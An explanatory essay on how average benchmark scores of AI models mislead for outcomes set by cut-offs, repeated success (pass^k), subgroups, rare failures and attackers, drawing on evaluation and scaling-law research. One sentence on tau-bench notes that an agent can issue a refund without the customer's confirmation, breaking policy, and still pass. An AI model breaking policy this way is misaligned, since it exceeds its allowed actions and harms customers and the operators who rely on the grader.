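# When average scores of AI models fail to predict outcomes decided by thresholds and worst cases

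## What an average score tells you and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions, programming tasks or photographs to label, with an agreed way of marking the answers. A marker scores each of an AI model's answers, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the developer publishes the average. Companies advertise their models by these averages, and buyers use them to choose between models. This often works well enough, but many outcomes that people care about depend instead on whether a result meets a threshold, whether the model gets the same task right every day for a year, who is affected by its errors, or whether one very bad failure happens at all. Two models with the same average can differ greatly on these things.

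*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The average score on the test then estimates the average over that population, which is the same as the expected score on one more question drawn from it. A score of 98% therefore means that a model given one try at a new question from the same source has about a 98% chance of answering correctly. With 1,000 questions, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is the square root of 0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.44 percentage points.

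*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together enough to justify reading an average score as how often one try at one random item succeeds. The test items must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; they must be independent draws from a single source; and there must be enough of them. However, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) says that people almost never care about a model's actual score on a particular benchmark.

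The outcomes people care about usually depend on more of the distribution, meaning which results occur and how often. For example, one model might write ten legal summaries, nine that score 80 out of 100 and one that scores 10, while another writes ten that each score 73. Both models average 73, but they differ in their quantiles. A quantile is the lowest score that at least a given share of results fall at or below. The uneven model's 50% quantile, or median, is 80, and its 10% quantile is 10. For the even model, every quantile is 73. The summary that scored 10 is the uneven model's lower tail, the rare and extreme low end of its results.

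(The phrase "long tail" has a second use. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, mean by it the knowledge that turns up rarely in training text. The two can overlap, since a model may do badly on just those rare topics, but a tail of results is a different thing from a tail of topics.)

### Outcomes that bend

The outcome someone cares about can be written as a function g of the model's results. In the simplest case, g depends only on p, the model's chance of success on a given item, which varies from item to item. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models benchmarks this way, with a separate success chance for each prompt, and the benchmark score is an estimate of the mean of those chances. If a customer runs the same task eight times and needs all eight runs to work, the chance of that is g(p) = p^8, assuming the runs are independent.

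There are two things one could compute here, and it is easy to mix them up. One is the mean of g(p) over the items, which is how often customers really get their eight successes. The other is g of the mean, which is what comes out if somebody takes the headline score and raises it to the eighth power. Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, relates them:

- If g curves upward, as p^8 does, the mean of g(p) is at least as large as g of the mean.
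- If g curves downward, the mean of g(p) is at most as large as g of the mean.

The proof uses the straight line that touches the curve at the mean value of p. A curve that bends upward lies on or above that line. The line's average height over all the items equals its height at the mean, because the differences above and below the mean cancel out. The curve's average height is therefore at least its height at the mean. By the same reasoning, the average height of a curve that bends downward is at most its height at the mean.

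If a model always gets one item right and gets another right half the time, its mean score is 0.75. Squaring the mean gives a 56% chance of two successes in a row on the same item. The actual chance is 62.5%, the average of 100% for the first item and 25% for the second.

The mean of g(p) equals g of the mean p for every possible spread of p only when g is a straight line. For example, if each wrong answer costs a firm one dollar to correct, a million answers at 98% accuracy will cost about $20,000 to correct however the errors are distributed, so the firm needs to know only the average. A cut-off is further from a straight line than any smooth curve because g jumps there, so an estimate from the average can be too high or too low.

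### Two models that both score 98%

Suppose model A has a 2% chance of failing on every item, while model B always fails on the same 2% of items and never fails on the others. Both score 98%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that two AI agents (models that act through software tools) have similar accuracy if they fail equally often, even if one always fails the same few tasks and the other can fail on any task.

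| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One try at a random item succeeds | 98% | 98% |
| Eight tries at the same random item all succeed | 85% | 98% |
| At least one of many tries at the same random item succeeds | nearly 100% | 98% |
| Success rate for a group whose items are exactly B's bad ones | 98% | 0% |
| An attacker who knows B's bad items gets a failure on the first try | 2% | 100% |
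| The same attacker gets a failure within 50 tries | 64% | 100% |

The 85% is 0.98^8. Model B gets 98% on that row because it succeeds on all eight tries at 98% of the items and fails every try at the rest. Estimating the eight-try result from the average score gives the right answer for Model A, which has the same p on every item. For Model B, whose p varies as much as a 98% average allows, the estimate is 13 points too low, as Jensen's inequality predicts. The models differ only when all eight tries are at the same item. On eight different items drawn at random, Model B also succeeds on all eight only 85% of the time.

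When only one of many tries has to succeed, more tries can raise the chance of success. Model A's chance of failing three times in a row is 0.02^3, or eight in a million. A user who can recognise a right answer therefore only has to ask Model A again, but asking Model B again doesn't help.

Some outcomes also depend on which items fail. If B's bad items all come from one group of users, for example speakers of one language, B is useless to that group and works perfectly for everyone else. An attacker who has the list of bad items can make B fail on the first try. A has no such list, so an attacker can only keep trying, with a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of at least one failure in 50 tries.

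Which model is better depends on the outcome that matters. A bank that runs the same routine transfer every night should want B, as long as it has checked that the transfer is not one of the bad items. A mathematician who can verify proofs by computer should want A. A public office that has to serve everyone should probably refuse B, at least until it finds the bad items and sends them to a person.

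The error bar doesn't distinguish the two models either. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, the variation between questions and the randomness of a model's answers to the same question. For A, the variation between questions is zero and the randomness is 0.0196. For B, the variation between questions is 0.0196 and the randomness is zero. The totals are identical, so the standard errors are too. A second run on the same items does separate the models. Each model fails about 20 of 1,000 items on the first run. On the second run, B fails the same items again, while A fails about 20 items of which, on average, fewer than one is a repeat.

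Real models lie somewhere between. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, on a scale from 0 to 1. Model B would score 0, and Model A would score 0.98 if error is measured by squared distance. The researchers took at least 30 answers to most questions from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are now well behind the frontier, and found that errors became more random the longer the models reasoned. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second finding is more tentative. Newer models are also inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task and found that agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. In *Measuring all the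 noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) studied differences between pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that randomness on the same question usually outweighed variation between questions. So it is unsafe to assume either pattern from a score alone.

### Six ways to go wrong

The two-model example illustrates several of the ways people misread an average. The full list follows.

- **Cut-offs:** where an outcome changes at a set value, as an exam result changes at the pass mark, a small shift near that value can matter more than a large shift elsewhere.
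- **Repeated success:** some jobs need every attempt to work, and the chance of that, which researchers write as pass^k for k attempts, can be far below the chance that one attempt works.
- **Groups:** most of the errors may fall on a few people, which is why some evaluators also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for whichever group the model serves worst.
- **Unequal costs:** a formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one failed task, though nobody would pay the same to avoid them.
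- **Rare events:** a failure that happens once in a million requests will almost certainly not show up in a test of 1,000 items, and a service with a billion requests will see it about a thousand times.
- **Attackers:** someone who wants a failure chooses the item, so the average over randomly drawn items is the wrong average.

Each of these calls for a different measure.

### A wrong summary and an unrepresentative test

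*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into selecting the items, scoring the model's answer to each, and aggregating the scores into one number. Most complaints about benchmarks are that the items do not resemble what people do with the model, which is a fault in selection. This section is about faults in aggregation, where the final number summarizes the scores wrongly.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes an old program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but whose errors fell heavily on women with darker skin. Reporting only the 90% was a wrong summary, since the results by group were available. If the testers had used only light-skinned faces, the problem would instead have been an unrepresentative test. The accuracy would have risen sharply with no change in the program, and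 no summary of those results could have revealed the errors on women with darker skin.

These two problems need different remedies. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and followed the original recipe closely, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. More or better test items would fix that kind of problem, which is common. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found many that rest on unclear definitions of what they measure. More items would not help in the two-model example, which assumed a flawless test with every item drawn from exactly the source that users draw from. Both models would still score 98% after a million more. Freiesleben and Zezulka also separate the two questions. In their scheme, carrying a score over to other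 datasets requires evidence that performance holds up there, while using a score to make a decision requires, among other things, a decision rule that reflects what the results are worth to the people concerned.

### How the average became the standard report

Average scores became the standard measure because they suited funders. In the mid-1980s many funders were wary of AI research because researchers had often promised more than they could deliver. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes how Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation in response. Wayne had a government standards institute build shared collections of recorded speech, and judged the programme by how well systems recognised it. The computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church later called the project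 "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Funders could plot progress over time, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing their systems every hour.

A single average score is ideal for comparing methods. By 1999 Yann LeCun's informal leaderboard for reading handwritten digits had one column of results, the test error, which ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear method down to 0.7% for the best neural network. That average was enough to show which method was better. Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that rankings of image models carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, even though the accuracies do not.

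Researchers kept averaging scores after the original purpose no longer applied. Language models can attempt almost any task, so benchmark builders began to pool many tasks into one figure. Burnell and colleagues point out that a plain average over BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, gives a task about understanding sports the same weight as one about cause and effect, and that researchers rarely defend such choices. They grant that a figure people can take in "at a glance" is useful, but they blame leaderboards, tight page limits and the rush to publish for the lack of more detailed reporting. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Readers who care about an outcome other than the average usually need the item-by-item results to work it out, and in most cases the researchers had not released them.

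## How a small change in an average becomes a large change past a cut-off

Suppose reviewers score a chatbot's replies out of 100, and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 10. Customers complain about any reply that scores below 40. That cut-off is three standard deviations below the mean, so 0.135% of replies fall below it, or 1,350 in a million.

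An update then lowers the mean to 68. The cut-off is now only 2.8 standard deviations away, and the share of bad replies nearly doubles to 0.256%. Few people comparing the two averages would worry about the change. If the mean drops to 65 instead, a shift of half a standard deviation, the share rises to 0.62%, 4.6 times what it was before the update.

On a bell curve, a given shift of the average towards a cut-off multiplies the share beyond it by more when the cut-off is further out. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises the share past a cut-off one standard deviation away from 15.9% to 21.2%, which multiplies it by about 1.3. The same shift multiplies the share past a cut-off four standard deviations away by 2.3. This happens because the curve's height z standard deviations from its mean is proportional to exp(−z²/2). Moving the curve d standard deviations towards the cut-off multiplies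 its height there by exp(zd − d²/2), which grows with z.

These figures also depend on the spread and shape of the distribution. If the update leaves the mean at 70 but widens the standard deviation from 10 to 11, the share of bad replies rises to 0.32%, which is higher than after the two-point drop. A Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve, would put 0.72% of replies past the cut-off before the update and 0.95% after a two-point drop. There would be more complaints from the start, but the drop would increase them by only a third.

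A large gain in the average can also leave every pass-or-fail result unchanged. If five students score 30 and five score 80 on a test with a pass mark of 60, the class average is 55. If a tutor then lifts the weak students to 55 and the strong ones to 95, the average rises to 75, but the same five students pass. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. Jump height grows steadily with training, but a coach who recorded only whether the athlete cleared the hurdle would see no progress for months, because the chance of clearing it stays near zero for a long time before climbing steeply.

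### Answers with many parts

A cut-off also arises when an answer counts only if every part is right, as with a long sum or a proof. If each of L parts is right with probability q, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability q^L.

| Accuracy on each part | 10 parts | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
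| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In an answer with 100 parts, raising the average accuracy per part from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the whole answer is correct from about 37% to about 90%. For L parts with accuracy q, that chance is q^L. When errors are rare, q^L is close to e raised to minus the expected number of errors per answer, L × (1 − q). The success rate is therefore about 37% with one expected error and about 90% with a tenth of one, whether the answer has 100 parts or 1,000.

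The 37% figure depends on the strong assumption that errors are independent. An average accuracy of 99% per part is compatible with getting anywhere from 0% to 99% of whole answers right. A model that makes exactly one mistake in every 100-part answer is at the bottom of that range, and a model that gets every part wrong in 1% of its answers and every part right in the rest is at the top. Real errors probably cluster, since a wrong early step in a calculation tends to spoil the later ones. Questions also differ in difficulty, and by Jensen's inequality that too pushes real success above the figure calculated from the average q.

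### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a long argument about whether larger language models gain new abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of examples. On a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), then scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, and models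 trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

Current models do such tasks easily, but the worry remains that dangerous abilities could appear without warning if useful ones can. People had also misread a flat curve before. When GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and roughly eight times the compute.

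In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They start from the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the loss per token is ℓ, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ). If errors on different tokens are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability e^(−Lℓ).

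Suppose that each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and then 0.025, and that answers are 20 tokens long. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 6.6 to 3.6, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.5, while the share of perfect answers rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the second might well too, so a graph of the scores would be flat at first and then jump. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, but the curves it produces look much like the published ones.

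They then tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they marked each answer as right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the same answers, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as q^L predicts.

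Their second piece of evidence came from BIG-Bench, which Wei and colleagues had also used. An earlier list had labelled some BIG-Bench abilities emergent, and over 92% of these appeared under just two scoring methods: exact match with the target answer, and whether the model's top choice on a multiple-choice question was correct. For LaMDA, the jumps vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability a model gives each option and the right answer.

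Researchers have produced such a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. As in the bell-curve example, a small change in the mean produced a large change in the share past the cut-off.

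### When the outcome really is all-or-nothing

Even if all of this is true, the jumps may still matter. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for answering 37 is not much use to them. Wei granted that a smoother measure would be very valuable if people could use it to predict exact-match scores, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

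This reply is only partly right in the arithmetic case. The user does face an all-or-nothing outcome, whichever metric is used. But a smooth measure is still useful when the forecaster knows the rule connecting it to that outcome. Accuracy in this case fell with length roughly in line with the formula, so tracking accuracy per digit would have given some warning of when whole sums would start to come out right.

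For many tasks, nobody knows the rule that decides success. Windows on Theory points out that a long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, and that people often can't say what the steps are until something has solved the task. So someone could predict a model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it would solve. But many real outcomes are less strict than exact match. A programmer who receives 100 lines of code with one wrong line can often fix it in a minute. Schaeffer and colleagues said they knew of no study measuring whether human judgements of quality have sharp cut-offs, and they did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

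Some jumps remain under a smoother metric. Wei pointed to a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss curve itself bends sharply as models grow. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, throughout training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all improved only after the training loss had dropped below a certain level, so the scoring method alone can't explain the jump.

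Luck in training is probably part of the explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its data. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average over all runs rose more gradually. The clusters remained when they measured loss instead of exact answers. Below a certain size, no run succeeded.

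Something similar happens in Qwen2.5, a family of language models. Researchers reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large always scored around 25% or above. Resetting a few layers of a small model is only a stand-in for training a large one from scratch, so how often scores split this way in frontier models is unknown. Where they do, the average score over runs may not be close to any actual model's score, and a company that can afford only one large run will get a score from one group or the other.

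### Why smooth loss did not give smooth scores

Training loss is among the most predictable quantities in machine learning. Researchers fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models and extend it to much larger ones. Wei noted that some of GPT-4's losses could be predicted from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but other behaviours could not be predicted even from models with half its compute.

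*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows how scoring steps make multiple-choice results harder to predict. It covers five model families and twelve benchmarks, and measures how closely the score on each question tracked training compute. The first score was the log of the probability that a model gives the correct choice out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probability so that the listed options add up to 100% reduced that share to about 40%. Marking the top option right or wrong lowered it further.

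Predictability is lost because the result also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but incorrectly if the full 0.6 is on one of them. The cut-off for a correct answer is therefore the probability of the most likely wrong option, which varies from model to model.

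These movements do not cancel out over thousands of questions, because moving probability between two wrong options changes the mark only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. So a smoother metric does not necessarily make scores easier to forecast, even though it removed the jumps for LaMDA.

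The problem extends beyond the marking of multiple-choice questions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related loss to task performance. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or no trend. Details of the set-up could also affect the results. On one reading-comprehension test, one training dataset looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, and another looked better when they measured it on computer code. Their data came from only two research projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may overcome these problems.

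### How good the forecasts have become

Better methods have already improved forecasts of benchmark accuracy. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. Their law is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy (rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero), C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They forecast accuracy on twelve benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

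Forecasting accuracy by first predicting the loss can also work. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted the loss on each of 17 tasks, converted each loss into an accuracy and combined the results. For a model left out of the fitting, the predicted combined score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes its forecasts with a neural network that takes the losses on individual tokens as input, because an average loss hides how those change.

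Noise in a model's score limits how accurately any method can forecast it. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats the amount the score moves between the last few copies saved during training as the minimum forecast error.

These successes mostly concern abilities that small models already have to some degree. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their trends only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. When every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extend, and this is the case that made emergent abilities alarming.

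van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a trend out of models that score near zero. They give the models help with each problem, for example by showing them the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. With enough help even weak models get some problems right, and accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases. The researchers fit one formula to model size and amount of help together, then set the help to zero to predict how a larger model will do alone.

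One test on GSM8K used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as much. That model scored 25.9%. A version of the method in which a stronger model steers the weak model's choice of words came within 3 points, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three maths and general-knowledge benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the standard method, fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, predicted nearly 100% for a larger one that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints missed by 3 points.

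This is strong evidence that a model can make measurable progress while its score stays near zero. The test was fairly narrow, though. The method needs verified worked solutions, which will be harder to get for problems at the edge of what models can do, and only one of the five model families was built for studying scale. Luck in training also affected the forecasts. When van Adrichem and colleagues used several training runs at most sizes, their GSM8K forecasts made with a stronger model's help had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used only the original run at each size.

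Forecasting a benchmark score to within 3 or 4 points is good, but an error that size can be far too large for an outcome that depends on many parts. Suppose someone forecasts an accuracy of 99.5% per part, give or take 0.4 points. An answer with 100 independent parts then has between a 40% and a 90% chance of being completely correct. A model's value to the people paying for it is even harder to forecast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved on technical measures about as scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI still discontinued it.

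## Tasks that must succeed every time

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and its average over a benchmark is the ordinary average score. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who has automatic tests for a piece of code, needs only one working version and can throw the others away. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. It suits an online shop that lets an AI agent handle refunds and needs it to get the same kind of request right again and again.

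If attempts at an item are independent, its pass^k and pass@k both follow from p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. All k attempts succeed with probability p^k, which is the item's pass^k. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is its pass@k. An item with p = 0.9 has a pass^8 of 43% and a pass@8 of 99.999999%. A benchmark's pass^k or pass@k is the average over all its items.

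Calculating pass^k and pass@k from pass@1 alone gives the wrong values when p varies between items. For two attempts, the mean of p² equals the square of the mean plus the variance of p, so squaring the average score understates pass^2 by the variance. The matching calculation for pass@2 overstates it by the same amount. For larger k, this method still understates pass^k and overstates pass@k, by Jensen's inequality, because p^k curves upward and 1 − (1 − p)^k curves downward.

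Suppose 80% of the shop's refund requests are routine, and the agent handles these correctly 99% of the time. The other 20% are awkward, and it handles these correctly half the time. Its average score is 89.2%.

| Measure | Routine requests | Awkward requests | True average | Estimate from 89.2% alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 99% | 50% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| pass@2 | 99.99% | 75% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
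| pass^2 | 98.0% | 25% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| pass^8 | 92.3% | 0.4% | 73.9% | 40.1% |

The estimate makes the agent look much worse at repeated work than it is, and somewhat better at succeeding on a second try. Even the true figure of 73.9% doesn't describe either kind of request well. The shop would do better to send the awkward requests to a person, if it can recognise them.

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, again because of Jensen's inequality, since the observed rate varies around the true p. For an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, this method gives 0.75^4, or 32%. A better method is to calculate the share of all possible sets of 4 runs that contain only successes. There are 70 such sets in 8 runs, and 15 contain only successes, so the estimate is 21%.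 In general, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of runs, c is the number of successes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

### Where pass^k came from

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with these estimates. Programmers already used pass@k for code, but Yao and colleagues wanted a measure for work like customer service. The benchmark has 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while using software tools to look up and change records. A program marks each run by comparing the final database with the only correct one and checking that the agent told the customer everything necessary.

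GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single try. Its pass^8 was about 25%, a severe drop for a shop. But if every task had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Some of the inconsistency may also have come from the simulated customer, whose wording changed from run to run. Yao and colleagues admit that an agent can break the policy by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

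GPT-4o is long out of date, and so is most of the τ-bench series. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' guide to its own model tests, lists the later τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking as legacy evaluations. But pass^k is still in use. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, evaluates them by pass^k on τ-bench and on τ-trait, which has 218 tasks and gives the simulated customers different personalities. Rabanser and colleagues ran newer agents repeatedly and found that they were still inconsistent.

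### Humanity's First Exam

The most direct test of current models uses very easy questions. Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a measure of the "reliability floor". One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

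The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The researchers sampled each prompt six times and did not let the models use web search or code (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

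Of the 18 models tested, the top five scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1. All five reached 100% on family pass@4, which counts success at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which counts only success every time.

| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Average of the top five | 96% to 98% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of the top five | within the same range | 80.5% |
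| Claude Fable 5.2 | not among the top five | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | not among the top five | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1. Even the weakest model could solve nearly every family at least once, so a developer who looked only at pass@4 would see almost no difference between that model and the best one.

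The results also show why pass@1 is a poor guide to repeated success. If Astra had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right independently, it would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families. The 70% estimate is therefore too low for tasks outside those families and too high for tasks in them.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. This is partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. But letting models reason for longer also helped much less with visual errors than with text and symbolic tasks, which makes sense if the model misread the picture to begin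 with.

These figures do not estimate how often models fail at easy questions in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter heavily favours hard questions. Suppose all five models fail one question on 1% of tries and another on 20%. Over the panel's 20 tries, the first question has an 18% chance of producing the one error it needs to be kept, while the second has a 99% chance. The researchers also required that a failure look absurd, so the test leans towards embarrassing mistakes.

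I think the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time on these prompts is still real, because both scores come from the same questions. But its size depends on how the prompts were selected, and a random sample of everyday questions would probably give a much smaller gap. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' 97.8%. The human figure can't be compared with a score that requires 16 correct answers.

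### When the answer key is wrong

Requiring consistent success makes a benchmark very sensitive to errors in its answer key. If the key is wrong for a random 1% of prompts, a perfect model loses one point of pass@1 but nearly four points on families of four, because one error makes the model fail the whole family. Twelve errors spread over ten of the 136 families would give a perfect model 97.8% on pass@1 and 92.6% on the family score, almost exactly Astra's scores.

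That probably did not happen, because at least three of the four human raters answered every seed question correctly. If a key were wrong, most of the raters would have had to make the same mistake. But the scores alone could not rule out a wrong key.

Wrong answer keys can also hide real failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, found errors throughout popular benchmarks. If 3% of the keys are wrong, developers may treat 97% as a perfect score and stop looking at the remaining failures, even though some are the model's mistakes. To avoid this, the researchers revised questions from fifteen benchmarks to remove as many mistakes and ambiguities as they could, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". The leading models of the time still failed some of the simple questions, including primary-school maths problems, and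 the questions they got wrong showed patterns.

Repeated runs help to distinguish errors in the answer key from errors by the model. If the key is wrong, a good model fails the item every time, but if the model fails only on some runs, it has usually made a mistake. When Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, they ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked by hand every task with little or no success. Someone still has to read the failures, because an ambiguous question can make a good model alternate between two sensible answers, and Vendrow and colleagues found questions on which models consistently struggle even though the key is correct.

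### How long a task can an agent finish?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it has a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80% success. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

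Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on every task, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It averages over both tasks and runs, so it can't separate consistent failures from random ones, though an estimate of pass^k from the eight runs could.

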